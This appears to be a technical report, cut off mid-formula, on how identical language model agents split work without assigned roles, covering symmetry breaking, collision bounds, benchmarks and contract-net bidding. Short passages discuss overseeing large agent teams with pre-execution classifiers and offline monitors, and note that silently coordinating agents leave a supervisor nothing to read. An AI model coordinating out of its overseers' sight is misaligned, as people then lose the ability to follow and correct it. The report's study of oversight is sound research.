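# Division of labor among language model agents without assigned roles

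## What dividing labor requires and what counts as assigning a role

A language model agent is a large language model (LLM) that runs in a loop with tools. It reads its situation, acts (runs a command, edits a file, searches the web), reads the result and acts again. Simon Willison quotes a shorter definition from Anthropic, "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Several agents on one task need a division of labor, in which different agents do different parts and the parts add up to the whole. Some builders write a job description for each agent. Others start many copies of a model with the same instructions and expect the agents to divide the work themselves.

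Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of research on agents, write one pass through the loop as a product of two probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(z, a \mid h) = \pi_{\text{reason}}(z \mid h) \cdot \pi_{\text{exec}}(a \mid h, z)$$

Here *h* is the history the agent has seen, *z* its internal reasoning, *a* the action it takes and *θ* the model's parameters. The survey uses the formula for single agents. Applied to a team, the formula implies that two agents with the same parameters and the same history draw their actions from the same distribution, so they can take on different work only by chance.

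Builders accept that problem because extra agents can be useful. Everything an agent reads stays in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once, and long sessions get slow and expensive as the window fills. According to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, a second agent can read dozens of files in its own window and return a summary. Independent tasks also finish sooner when they run in parallel, and an agent that didn't see the work being done can check it without inheriting its assumptions. The same guide advises against extra agents for small jobs, for sequences in which each step needs the full output of the previous one, and for edits to a single file.

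### Four jobs in any division of labor

In a small example project, three agents (A, B and C) receive a request for a program that reads a file of shared household bills, works out who owes whom and prints a summary.

Someone has to split the task. This one divides easily into reading, calculating and summarizing, but many tasks don't. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent took a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. This was a single large task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini divided the work by having an established compiler handle a random majority of the kernel's files and leaving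 only the rest to the new one, so that different agents met different bugs. This required no new roles and no messages between agents.

Once the work is divided, each part needs an agent to do it. Malone and Crowston's 1994 survey, *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, treats allocation as a case of sharing a scarce resource, the workers' time. Any method for sharing a machine or a budget could therefore be used to allocate work, including first come, first served; a priority order; a manager's decision; or bidding. For the bills program, A could hand out the three parts, or each agent could choose what it likes. In models that Malone built with Smith, central assignment needed less coordination than decentralized markets but was disrupted more when a processor failed.

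Agents must also manage the dependencies between the parts. Malone and Crowston define coordination itself as "managing dependencies between activities". B cannot run the calculator on real bills until A has finished the reader. The reader's output must reach the calculator in a form the calculator can use. A and B must not write to the same settings file at the same time. An agent can keep track of all this when there are three parts, but not when there are thousands. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, reports that agents writing a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem lost track of the project and duplicated work until they had a shared graph of which statements depended on which.

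Finally, someone must join the results and repair them. Suppose A's reader stores amounts in cents and B's calculator treats them as euros. Each part passes its own tests, but the joined program charges a flatmate a hundred times too much. Someone has to notice the error, decide which part is wrong and reopen work that its maker considers finished. Malone and Crowston's table of dependencies has no row for this, yet it took up much of Carlini's effort. Late in the compiler project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks to block such changes.

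Billinger and Workiewicz (2019) cite a different list, by the organization theorists Puranam, Alexy and Reitzig, that includes the distribution of rewards. The bills project doesn't need rewards because all three agents serve one request, and Malone and Crowston had already observed that a programmer usually controls a program module's incentives completely. It is no longer safe to assume such control once different people instruct the agents.

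### Five degrees of assignment

A role is a standing description of what an agent should do, must not do and may decide. Several arrangements fall between a full role and no instruction, and published experiments often use the same word for different ones. The degree of assignment is how much of the division someone outside the team fixes. The table shows the bills project at each degree, from B's side.

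| Degree | Fixed from outside | What B receives besides the request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | An identifier or a turn order | "You are agent 2 of 3." |
| 2 | A rank | "You are a helper. Agent A leads and will give you work." |
| 3 | A named function | "You write the calculator. Do not change the reader or the summary." |
| 4 | A function that the software enforces | The same text, plus file permissions that let B write only to the calculator |

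At degree 0, all three agents probably begin with the reader, since it is the obvious place to start. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents that ran on the same model and started at the same time gave their code branches exactly the same name.

A number can help agents divide the work, even though it contains no information about bills or calculators and so is not a role. If all three agents reason alike and arrive at the same ordered list (reader, calculator, summary), B can take the second item and trust the others to take theirs. In the method of *Theory of Scene* (2026), each agent derives the division for the whole team and uses a public label to pick out its own share, without exchanging messages. The method depends on the agents reasoning alike. If C's list has four items because C counts the tests separately, the numbers no longer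 correspond to parts of one plan. *Theory of Scene* uses "role" for the bare label, unlike this report, and distinguishes labels that only tell agents apart (degree 1 in the table) from labels that already name each agent's part (degree 3).

Degree 1 also covers turn order, which works differently because later agents can read what earlier agents did. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) gave three agents the same prompt: "You are one of three agents collaboratively solving this problem. Continue the work." Each agent also received its position in the order and the shared history. Any difference in their behavior could come from the position, the history or both.

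Giving agents ranks determines who makes decisions, but not who does which task. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead and 999 helpers that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The lead was prompted to split the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers were prompted to expect work from the lead. The prompt did not match any helper to any part of the proof, so the work was still allocated within the team, but by a member with the authority to do so.

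Full roles begin when agents are given named functions. Yang and colleagues describe a role as a contract that states what an agent must and must not do. A Planner, for example, must break the problem down and must not state a final answer. The paper attributes the division of labor to the prohibitions. The bills project supports this, since the instruction "You write the calculator" does not by itself stop B from also writing the reader. A role can also include a decision right, which is the power to settle a matter for the whole team. The paper's Reviewer decides when to submit an answer for grading, and this right matters at least as much as the work the Reviewer does.

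A role prompt is only text, so a model may ignore it. At degree 4, software enforces the role. Yang and colleagues had their Planner write in a fixed format with no field for a final answer, so it could not submit one. But the software enforces only what the format restricts, and the Planner could still do the calculations it was supposed to leave to others.

Real teams mix degrees of role assignment. Most of Carlini's agents picked whatever problem looked most obvious next, while a few had standing jobs such as merging duplicate code or writing documentation. The degree of assignment also doesn't describe what agents end up doing. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes static role allocation, which happens before the work starts, from dynamic allocation, in which agents choose or change roles as they go. If C decides to act as tester halfway through the bills project,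 the team has a tester even though nobody assigned that role.

A role-free team is one at degree 0 or 1, where all agents get the same instructions and none is assigned a function. Whether such a team can divide its labor depends on which degree it is at. When Yang and colleagues deleted the role prompts, specialization largely disappeared and first answers got no worse. But their agents kept their places in the order, so the result applies to degree 1 and is not evidence that identical agents with nothing to tell them apart will manage equally well.

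### Two traditions and three sources of order

Researchers in distributed artificial intelligence took up these problems around 1980 and specified the coordination before any agent ran. In *A Framework for Distributed Problem Solving* (1979), Smith had nodes with a task negotiate contracts with nodes that could do it. Davis and Smith, in *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (1981), presented this two-way negotiation as a natural extension of how earlier programs passed control between their parts. Later work defined roles separately from the agents that filled them. Yang and colleagues mention Moise+, which specified an organization's structure, functions and duties separately, and electronic institutions, which kept the norms outside the agents. Designers of such systems could make violations impossible or punish them. They could assume a good deal about each agent,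 because a programmer had written out its beliefs, goals and plans.

Language model frameworks started by imitating the human workplace. In 2023, ChatDev and MetaGPT modeled a software company and wrote job titles such as programmer and product manager into the agents' prompts. In *Contemporary Agent Technology*, Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) classify both as systems with hand-written, static profiles, and warn that the field may spend its effort on problems that earlier agent research has already addressed. The warning is fair, but the earlier solutions only partly apply. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) write that builders can no longer assume, as classical methods could, that an agent responds the same way each time, that a message arrives in the expected form, and that its meaning stays the same as agents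 pass it along.

Proposals for getting order without assigned functions draw on three sources. The first is an explicit protocol, a fixed set of message types with rules about who may send each one and when. For example, B might have to announce "I take the calculator" and wait for objections before using it. The second is learned norms, or conventions, which each agent follows because it expects the others to. If all three agents habitually check for existing work before they begin, none of them has to announce anything. The third is an organizational scaffold, a structure around the agents such as a lead, a task board or an approval step. Builders combine these three sources freely. Martin's team had a lead by design, and its members claimed tasks in a shared database that the prompt left them largely free to use as they chose.

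### Reliable and overseeable

A team is reliable if its division of labor works consistently across runs. Four measures capture most of this: duplicated work (agents A and B both write the reader), uncovered work (no agent writes the summary), conflicts (one agent's change breaks or overwrites another's), and success at equal cost.

No single measure of division of labor is enough. For example, agents may have few conflicts because they coordinate well or because they barely collaborate. Anthropic had groups of agents build a game together and counted how many of their proposed changes made it into the shared code. Two of the newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, did well on this measure, largely because their agents rarely edited one another's files.

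Matching the computation used by the designs being compared needs the most care. In another Anthropic experiment, 45 agents with identical prompts and a shared forum found 266 software vulnerabilities, while agents working separately found 21. But the team used 27 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) against 6.5 million, and about half its finds were outside the directories the separate agents were told to search. Inside those directories, the two methods found roughly the same number of vulnerabilities per token. Differences in information can distort a comparison just as badly. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite a proof by Ao and colleagues that when two designs differ in tools, retrieved material or transcript length as well as in coordination, the gain cannot be attributed to coordination. Researchers also differ in how they handle computation. Yang and colleagues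 fix the total number of model calls, while Nechepurenko and Shuvalov let total computation vary and report it as part of the result.

A team is overseeable when a person can learn who is doing what and why, and can stop or correct it in time. A reliable team may not be overseeable. If three agents silently work out the same plan and each take a different part, they waste no effort but leave no messages for a supervisor to read. Written roles help less than they seem to, because "B writes the calculator" describes only what B should do. Yang and colleagues point out that nothing records which clauses of a role an agent actually followed.

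The "in time" part of the definition is hard to meet. In Martin's experiment, a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate software monitor reviewed the team's actions offline. The classifier could prevent harm that the monitor could only find afterward. A thousand agents worked for 28.7 hours, far more activity than a person could follow directly, so anyone supervising such a team depends on what the software checks and reports.

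## Why identical agents choose the same task

The simplest case is a game in which two players each pick one of two actions without seeing the other's pick. Both receive 1 if the picks differ and 0 if they match. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) calls this the XOR game, after the logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. In the bills project, A and B play this game whenever each has to choose between the reader and the calculator.

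If both players run the same deterministic program on the same input, they make the same pick and score 0 every time. Reasoning about each other doesn't help, because both players reason identically. If A expects B to choose the reader and so takes the calculator, B does the same. If A adds another step to account for this, so does B. If each player flips a fair coin instead, they choose differently half the time.

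### Angluin's theorem

In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin proved a much more general result about networks of processors. Her processors have no names, run the same program and use no randomness, but they can send one another messages. They have to elect a leader, which means that exactly one processor ends up in a state marked "leader" and all the others in a state marked "not leader". This task represents symmetry breaking in general. *Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks*, by Boldi, Shammah and colleagues, points out that a leader can give every other processor a unique number, and that processors with unique numbers can elect the one with the smallest.

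The chapter *Leader election* in Aspnes's lecture notes presents the proof as an induction over rounds, which is easiest to follow for processors that sit in a ring and act in lockstep. All of them start in the same state, so they send the same messages and therefore receive the same messages. Since they also run the same program, they all start the next round in the same state as each other. If one processor ever declares itself leader, all the others do so in the same round. Angluin's own argument, as described in Itai and Rodeh's *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, uses a ring of four in which opposite processors are always in the same state, so if one becomes leader, the one opposite it does too.

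This proof holds however many messages the processors send and whatever the messages contain, so identical processors can exchange messages forever and remain identical.

Whether identical processors can single one out depends on how they are linked and when they act. *Symmetry and Computability in Anonymous Networks* (Kranakis, 1996) reports Angluin's finding that four processors in a cycle cannot establish a center, but that processors can if each is linked to all the others. In a smaller example from Boldi and colleagues, two linked processors cannot elect a leader if they act in lockstep, but they can if only one acts at a time, because the first move makes them different.

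Random bits let identical processors make different choices. In the simplest method that Itai and Rodeh propose, each of the *a* remaining processors volunteers with probability 1/*a*. A single volunteer becomes leader. If several volunteer, only they continue to the next attempt, and if none do, all *a* try again. For a large ring this takes about 2.44 attempts on average. The processors must know how many of them there are, and no fixed number of attempts guarantees a leader, because each attempt can fail to produce exactly one volunteer.

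### How far chance alone can go

Language model agents normally act with some randomness. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software draws one. At a temperature setting of 0, the software always takes the most probable piece, and higher temperatures make the others more likely. Because of this randomness, Angluin's theorem does not imply that two copies of a model will always choose the same task. They do so as often as two draws from the same distribution match.

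*Theory of Scene* contains a bound on how well this can work. Suppose *N* agents each choose one of *K* tasks at the same moment, and all draw independently from one distribution. Then

$$P(\text{all choose differently}) \le \prod_{n=1}^{N-1}\left(1-\frac{n}{K}\right)$$

The right-hand side is the result for agents that choose evenly among the tasks. The first agent can choose any task, the second chooses a different one with probability 1 − 1/*K*, the third then avoids both with probability 1 − 2/*K*, and so on. Choosing evenly makes collisions least likely. For two agents, the chance of a collision is the sum of the squared task probabilities, which is smallest when all the probabilities are equal.

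With two agents and eight tasks, the upper bound on the probability that the agents all choose different tasks is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. With five agents and five tasks, it is 4/5 × 3/5 × 2/5 × 1/5, or 0.038, so even in the best case they all choose different tasks in only about one attempt out of 26. The probability that all five agents miss any given task is then (4/5)⁵, or 0.33, so on average they cover 67% of the tasks and duplicate effort on some of those.

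As long as every agent draws from the same distribution, no choice of model, shared prompt or temperature can beat the bound, and most distributions do worse. In the bills project, three agents that chose evenly among three parts would each take a different part 22% of the time. If each agent instead chooses the reader with probability 0.8, because it is the obvious place to start, and each of the other parts with probability 0.1, the figure drops to 4.8%.

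The bound applies to a single round in which all agents choose at the same time. If agents can notice a collision and try again, choosing at random works reasonably well. Language models often do worse than random choice.

### Tests on language models

DivvyBench, the benchmark in *Theory of Scene*, gives two copies of a model eight targets, such as colored balls on a table or rooms to search. At each step, both agents choose a target simultaneously, without exchanging messages. In the Competitive setting, an agent takes a target only if the other agent picks a different one. In the Cooperative setting, the agents take a target only if both pick it in the same step. The Mixed setting contains both kinds of target. An episode succeeds only if the team takes all eight targets within ten steps.

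Each agent had a public label, Leader or Follower, that gave it no authority and no targets of its own. In a preliminary test on the ball-picking version, agents at temperature 0 completed no Competitive episodes, with or without the labels. Given the same scene, both agents chose the same salient ball, collided, revised their choice in the same way and collided again. At a higher temperature, they chose different balls on some steps, but the added randomness also made them fail to choose the same ball in the Cooperative setting.

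The main comparison used a temperature of 0.7 and 150 episodes per setting:

| How the agents decide | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action in view | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% | 64.7% |
| Predict the teammate and respond | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 71.1% |
| Derive a division from the scene | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

Prediction works badly for the same reason that A's cleverness failed in the XOR game. An agent that predicts its own copy mostly repeats its own reasoning. Its predictions were about 30% accurate in the Competitive setting, where they would have been useful. They were over 90% accurate in the Cooperative setting, but agents do well there without them.

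In the third method, described earlier, each agent derives the whole division and uses its label to find its own share. To derive the division, the agent judges whether the labels and the scene already settle who owns what, and whether each target needs all the agents at once, only one agent, or several stages in turn. The result held on three other models. But the builder also used the prompt to tell the agents to put the targets in a standard order and divide them, which supplied much of the solution.

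Two players who picked at random among the remaining targets would complete about 98% of Competitive episodes, since they need to choose different targets only four times and the ten steps allow for six collisions. The two ordinary methods scored far below that. Random players would almost never complete a Cooperative episode, but the third method handles both settings.

A further test examined whether the reasoning worked without labels to distinguish the agents. At temperature 0, agents that used the third method but received identical descriptions completed 0.7% of Competitive episodes. Naming them A0 and A1 raised this to 92.7%, and naming them Leader and Follower raised it to 100%. Without labels, agents completed at most 12.7% at higher temperatures. The agents therefore needed both the reasoning and a distinction between them, since the preliminary test had already shown that the distinction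 alone didn't help.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found that agents did worse in a signaling game when they knew they were copies. One player sees a cat or a dog, and the other must guess which. The first player can switch a light on or off for free, though the two have never agreed what the light means, or pay to reveal the animal and secure a modest reward. GPT-5.2 chose the safe reveal in about 75% of cases. When the prompt added that the partner was an identical copy, the rate fell to about 5%. The model now relied on the light, as if a copy were bound to read it the same way, but copies did not read it consistently. Newer models were not reliably better, and GPT-5.6 Sol revealed far less often than GPT-5.2. The game requires agents to agree on a meaning rather than divide tasks, but it casts doubt on whether copies can settle an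 arbitrary choice just by knowing that they are copies.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in about 53,000 one-shot games, telling each model that its counterparts ran the same model. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint outcome to +1 for the best, with 0 matching a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing its action alone. The models did worst in games that rewarded players for choosing different actions. Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5 on these games, but above 0 on games that rewarded matching actions. Model size did not predict success among the 11 open-weight models, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters.

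Two larger commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the benchmark in nearly all the two-player games. However, the software queried the two copies as Player 1 and Player 2. If the prompts revealed those numbers, the players no longer drew from one distribution, and a capable model could use the numbers to break the tie. The result would then be consistent with the argument. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two commercial models out of the larger team games because of the cost, so we don't know whether they would divide work among four or six agents.

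Agents that choose repeatedly have a chance to notice that they are stuck. In *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025), each agent is a node in a ring of 3, 5 or 11 and must pick one of two colors, ideally one that neither neighbor has. Because the number of nodes is odd, at least one pair of neighbors always shares a color. When all the nodes have the same color, each one sees that it matches its neighbors and switches, so they all have the same color again.

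GPT-4.1 Nano stayed almost completely stuck in this loop. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 got out, and the private notes it carried from step to step show how. It began by avoiding its neighbors' colors and later added a rule to wait one turn before switching. The rule worked because the agents adopted it at different times. If they had all waited together, they would have stayed stuck. In one run on the ring of five, three nodes held their color while the other two kept switching, and that broke the pattern. So chance separated the agents here too, and o3's reasoning made use of the difference. On average, a simple program in which each node updates its color with probability 0.3 still came closer to the optimum than o3 on all three rings, though o3 was better at keeping a good coloring once it had one.

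In less formal trials, one GPT-5.1 agent found a standard solution. The prompt gave every node a number, and the agent wrote itself a rule that the node with the smallest number should switch while the others stay.

The same problem occurs in work that looks much more open-ended. In the Anthropic experiment in which 18 of 30 agents gave their code branches the same name, "mvp-game-loop", the agents could have chosen from a huge number of names. Two agents picked at random from the 30 had a 35% chance of sharing that one. Having many options does little to prevent duplicates when the model strongly favors one. In other Anthropic tests, agents with no guidance on subject matter repeatedly titled their first short story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When each agent in a group had to build its own impressive project, over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that computes realistic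 images by following rays of light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Those agents could talk to one another but still ran into similar failures on similar projects.

Identical choices waste effort on duplicate work and can also bring down a shared system. In another experiment, agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. Each agent tried to get its jobs through by sending requests as often as possible, up to 30 times per second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests.

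### When agents are not identical

Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than these did, because they will have different backgrounds and run on different models. Agents on real teams also rarely act at exactly the same time. For example, one agent may finish reading a file before another, and their histories differ from then on.

Agents can amplify small differences of this kind. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) starts from reports of driverless cars from a single company that blocked one another at narrow intersections and in parking lots. In its design, each vehicle keeps both ways of passing open, watches which one the other vehicle seems to prefer and adjusts its own preference. The adjustment is deliberately sensitive, so a slight preference quickly becomes a firm choice. Two vehicles with the same strategy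 can then pass each other without exchanging messages. The analysis covers only two agents and relies on each seeing the other's behavior unfold. A language model agent that reads files for ten minutes before it writes anything gives its teammates much less evidence of which task it will choose.

Different information also leads agents to choose different tasks, even when they need to choose the same one. *Theory of Scene* includes a test in which one of the two agents saw the list of targets in reverse. For agents that simply took the most useful action in view, success in the Competitive setting rose from 40.7% to 94.7%, because each chose the target at the top of its own list. In the Cooperative setting, success fell from 96.7% to 0%. A team that relies on accidental differences to divide its work may therefore fail at tasks that require agreement.

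Accidental differences between agents can also disappear. Patil and colleagues trained teams of small neural networks (not language models) with and without a built-in way to break ties. In a game where agents gathered food that kept appearing at random places, the agents already differed in position, and the tie-breaker made no difference. In a combat game, teams without the tie-breaker won every battle of the kind they had trained on but none in a larger scenario they had not seen. Teams with it won 83% of the familiar battles and about half in the larger scenario.

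The remaining option, and the one most builders would choose, is to let the agents talk. By Angluin's argument, this should help only if something makes their messages differ. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested it on the dining philosophers, a classic puzzle about shared resources. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all grab their left fork at once, no one can eat and the group is deadlocked.

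Without messages, Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90% of episodes. One round of messages before each move barely lowered the rate (to 86.7%), but with three rounds, none of the 20 episodes deadlocked. In a single round, all the agents write before they have read anything, so they tend to announce the same plan. With more rounds, they can read each other's plans and change their own. Small random differences in the first messages presumably then grow into different plans. The agents carried out their stated intention only 76% of the time, but that was evidently enough to avoid deadlock.

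In the same experiment, philosophers that moved at random also served as a comparison, and they deadlocked in 13% of episodes. The five language models deadlocked in between 25% (GPT-5.2) and 90% of episodes. With 20 to 30 episodes per model, GPT-5.2's rate is not clearly different from the random rate.

### Cheap ways to break the tie

Four inexpensive remedies appear in this research, and none requires a role. They differ in what the builder has to fix from outside.

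| Remedy | What makes the agents differ | Degree of assignment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A number from the builder | 1 | Agents must arrive at the same ordered list of tasks |
| Turn order | Later agents see earlier choices | 1 | Waiting time grows with the team |
| Shared random number | A number that each agent draws and announces | 0 | Agents need a channel and a common sorting rule |
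| Staggered start | A delay before the first move | 1 if the builder sets the delays, 0 if agents draw them | A short gap may leave earlier choices invisible |

An identifier is the easiest way to make identical agents act differently, since it adds only a few words to the prompt and requires no messages. In the dining philosophers problem, Hasan and BusiReddyGari told even-numbered philosophers to reach for the right fork first and odd-numbered ones to reach for the left, and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped deadlocking. Agents also need a rule for using their numbers, which the prompt supplied in that experiment. GPT-5.1 came up with its own rule on the colored ring.

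Taking turns doesn't require the agents to think alike, because each can see what is already taken. When agents in the dining philosophers problem moved one at a time, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick never deadlocked. Claude Opus 4.5 still deadlocked in 60% of episodes, largely because it kept choosing to wait until time ran out. Someone also has to set the order, and Patil and colleagues observe that identical agents face the original problem again when they try to agree on who goes first. The software that starts the agents can set the order instead, as in the role-free teams of Yang and colleagues.

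A shared random number is the only one of the four that lets a large team at degree 0 split its work almost at once. Each agent draws a number, announces it, and sorts all the announced numbers. The agent with the smallest number takes the first task on the list, the next agent takes the second, and so on. Every agent gets the same instruction, which doesn't assign anyone a particular task. Patil and colleagues prove that when identical players each share *k* random bits, their chance of choosing different actions is at most their chance of drawing different numbers. That chance follows the collision formula from earlier in this section, with 2ᵏ possible numbers in place of *K* tasks. Five agents that pick directly among five tasks succeed 3.8% of the time. If they first draw 16-bit numbers, which have 65,536 possible values, they succeed 99.98% of the time.

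The randomness has to feed into a tie-breaking rule. In Diamond Attention, the tie-breaker that Patil and colleagues built, each agent takes account only of teammates with higher random numbers. The agent with the highest number acts on its own, and the others adapt to it. This solved the XOR game every time with two and three players. When random noise inside the network replaced the ranking, success fell to 50% and 22% respectively, exactly the collision bound. Training failed at five players because untrained agents acting at random almost never produce a clean split to learn from. Language model agents can skip this training, since a prompt can state the rule. They should get their numbers from a software random number generator, because a model that names a number itself draws it from the same kind of uneven distribution that caused the collisions.

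A random wait is one simple way to stagger the start. When Hasan and BusiReddyGari told the philosophers to wait a turn or two at random before picking up a fork, deadlock fell to 0 in 20 episodes. For longer work, the delay has to exceed the time an agent needs to make its choice visible. If B starts ten seconds after A, but A reads files for a minute before announcing its choice, B still can't see what A will choose. Teams that work together repeatedly may not need these devices, because they can settle ties by conventions that form over time.

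With identifiers and a known list of tasks, a supervisor can often predict who will do what before the run starts. Random numbers and random delays produce a different division each time, so the software has to record the draws for anyone to reconstruct it later. All four remedies keep agents from choosing the same task, but they don't take into account what each agent already knows. If A has read the bank's file format and B has not, a number or a place in the queue is as likely to assign the file reader to B as to A.

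## Announcing tasks, bidding for them and awarding them

If agent A has already read the bank's file format and agent B has not, A should write the file reader. But the other agents can't see what A has read, so an agent with a task to hand out has to ask. In a bidding protocol, that agent describes the task, the others reply with what they can offer, and it gives the task to one of them. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes the classic version.

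Smith's agents were computers in a network, called nodes. A node with a task to hand out is the task's manager, and the node that carries it out is the contractor. Each role applies only to that task, so a node can manage one task while working as contractor on another. A contractor that splits its task and hands on the pieces becomes their manager. All the nodes can therefore run the same program and still do different work.

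### The messages

The table follows one task through the protocol. In the bills project, C has split the job and needs someone to write the reader.

| Message | Sender | Contents | In the bills project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Manager | Who may bid, a short description of the task, the form of a bid, a deadline | C asks for a file reader from agents that can run code, and wants to know which bank formats they have read |
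| Bid | Possible contractor | The abilities that matter for this task | A lists this bank's format, B lists none |
| Award | Manager | The full task and the data needed to start | C sends A the sample file and the required output |
| Interim report | Contractor | A partial result | A sends a reader that handles dates but not yet amounts |
| Final report | Contractor | The result | A sends the finished reader |
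| Termination | Manager | An order to stop, which also ends any subcontracts | C cancels the task because the user has typed in the bills by hand |

Smith's own example was a simulated network that mapped vehicle traffic. The managers were nodes with computing power but no sensors, so they needed sensor nodes to supply them with signals. Their announcement limited bidding to nodes that had a sensor and were in the right area, and each bid had to give the bidder's position and list its sensors. One bidder offered three sensors, and the award named the two it should use. Sensor nodes chose to bid to the nearest manager, and each manager chose a set of bidders that covered its area with a suitable mix of sensors.

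A manager has the whole task and all the bids for it, but its only information about a contractor is what the bid contains. A contractor has information on its own abilities and workload and can compare announcements from several managers, but it doesn't see rival bids and gets the full task only with the award.

If the manager has to address each of *n* possible contractors separately, one task takes up to 2*n* + 2 messages: *n* announcements, *n* bids, one award and one final report. If the manager can announce the task to everybody in one message, the maximum falls to *n* + 3. For a team like Martin's, with one lead and 999 helpers, addressing each helper separately would take up to 2,000 messages per task. This overhead makes bidding better suited to large tasks than small ones.

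Smith limited message traffic in ways that have drawbacks. Managers don't tell losing bidders that they lost. Bids are binding, so a node with several bids outstanding can win two tasks at once, and the second has to wait. A manager that gets no bids can't tell whether no node is able to do the task or all of them are busy. It can ask the nodes to reply immediately if they are busy, ineligible or prefer another task, and use the replies to decide whether to wait or relax its requirements.

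### What an award settles, and what it doesn't

If a manager awards each task once, every task has exactly one owner, and two agents won't both write the reader. (Smith's sensor managers hired several contractors on purpose.) The manager also monitors the task and announces it again if the contractor breaks down. Smith's messages barely cover what agents owe one another when the plan behind an award stops making sense.

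Awards also help a supervisor, because each one links a task, a manager and a contractor by name. But Smith deliberately avoided a central register, so each manager knows only its own contracts. A person who wants a full list of contracts needs software that logs the messages.

Bidding among identical agents still requires a way to decide which one manages the first task. Otherwise, if A, B and C all receive the bills request at the same moment, each may split it and announce the same three parts.

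The protocol also rests on three assumptions: that someone has split the work well, that bids are honest and accurate, and that a message means the same to its sender and its reader. Even if all three hold, awarding tasks one at a time can give a poor result. Suppose A and B must each take one of two tasks, at these costs:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 2 |
| Agent B | 2 | 10 |

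The manager announces task 1 first. A bids 1, B bids 2, and A wins. That leaves B with task 2 at a cost of 10, for a total of 11, even though every bid was truthful and every award went to the lowest bidder. The best assignment gives task 2 to A and task 1 to B, for a total of 4. The manager would have found it by announcing task 2 first, but had no way of knowing that.

One remedy is a combined auction, in which the manager announces both tasks together, collects all four bids and picks the assignment with the lowest total. Agents may also need to bid on bundles, because doing one task can reduce the work needed for another. An agent that has learned the file format to write the reader can test the reader with little extra work. However, the number of possible bundles grows quickly, and ten tasks allow 1,023.

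Another remedy is to let agents make new contracts with each other after the awards. If A and B swap tasks, A's cost rises by 1 and B's falls by 8, so B could pay A anything between 1 and 8 and both would gain. They have to swap in a single deal, because if either handed over its task first, the other would hold two.

The difficulty of finding the best assignment depends on the kind of problem. *A Formal Analysis and Taxonomy of Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (Gerkey and Matarić, 2004) classifies problems by whether a robot can do one task at a time or several, whether a task needs one robot or several, and whether the plan covers only present tasks or also future ones. The example with A and B belongs to the simplest class (one task per robot, one robot per task, no planning ahead), for which fast methods find the best answer. When tasks need several robots or the plan includes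 future tasks, no known method finds the best answer quickly in every large case. Teams of language model agents usually have a queue of work, so their assignment problems tend to fall into a hard class. Their tasks also depend on one another, which the classification doesn't cover.

### How well the work was split

Smith recommended the protocol for problems that break into fairly independent subtasks, which agents can carry out with little further communication. Bidding would not have helped Carlini's agents with the Linux kernel, because they all had the same single task.

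*Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) measures the effects of splitting and bidding separately. A language model splits a question into at most four steps, because errors tended to cascade in longer plans, and two models then bid for the steps. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the weaker model alone scored 71.7%. When that model also did the planning, the split raised the score to 83.3%, and the auction raised it to 90.0%. With the stronger model as planner, the split added half a percentage point and the auction added 3.3. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the exact figures mean little, but a bad split can lower the score as much as awarding steps to the wrong model.

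### How accurate the bids are

Smith's sensor nodes bid by reporting facts such as their position and equipment. But a language model agent has to estimate its chance of success, and it often gets this wrong.

In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models to forecast their success and token use on 93 real software repairs. The models solved between 75% and 81% of the tasks, but their average forecasts ranged from 61% to 93%. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 forecast success better than using the average success rate for every task. The forecasts of token use were worse. Gemini 3 Pro Preview forecast about 1,800 tokens per task and used about 56,000.

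In a simulated auction, the software turned each forecast into the price at which the model would break even:

$$b = \frac{c + f(1-p)}{p}$$

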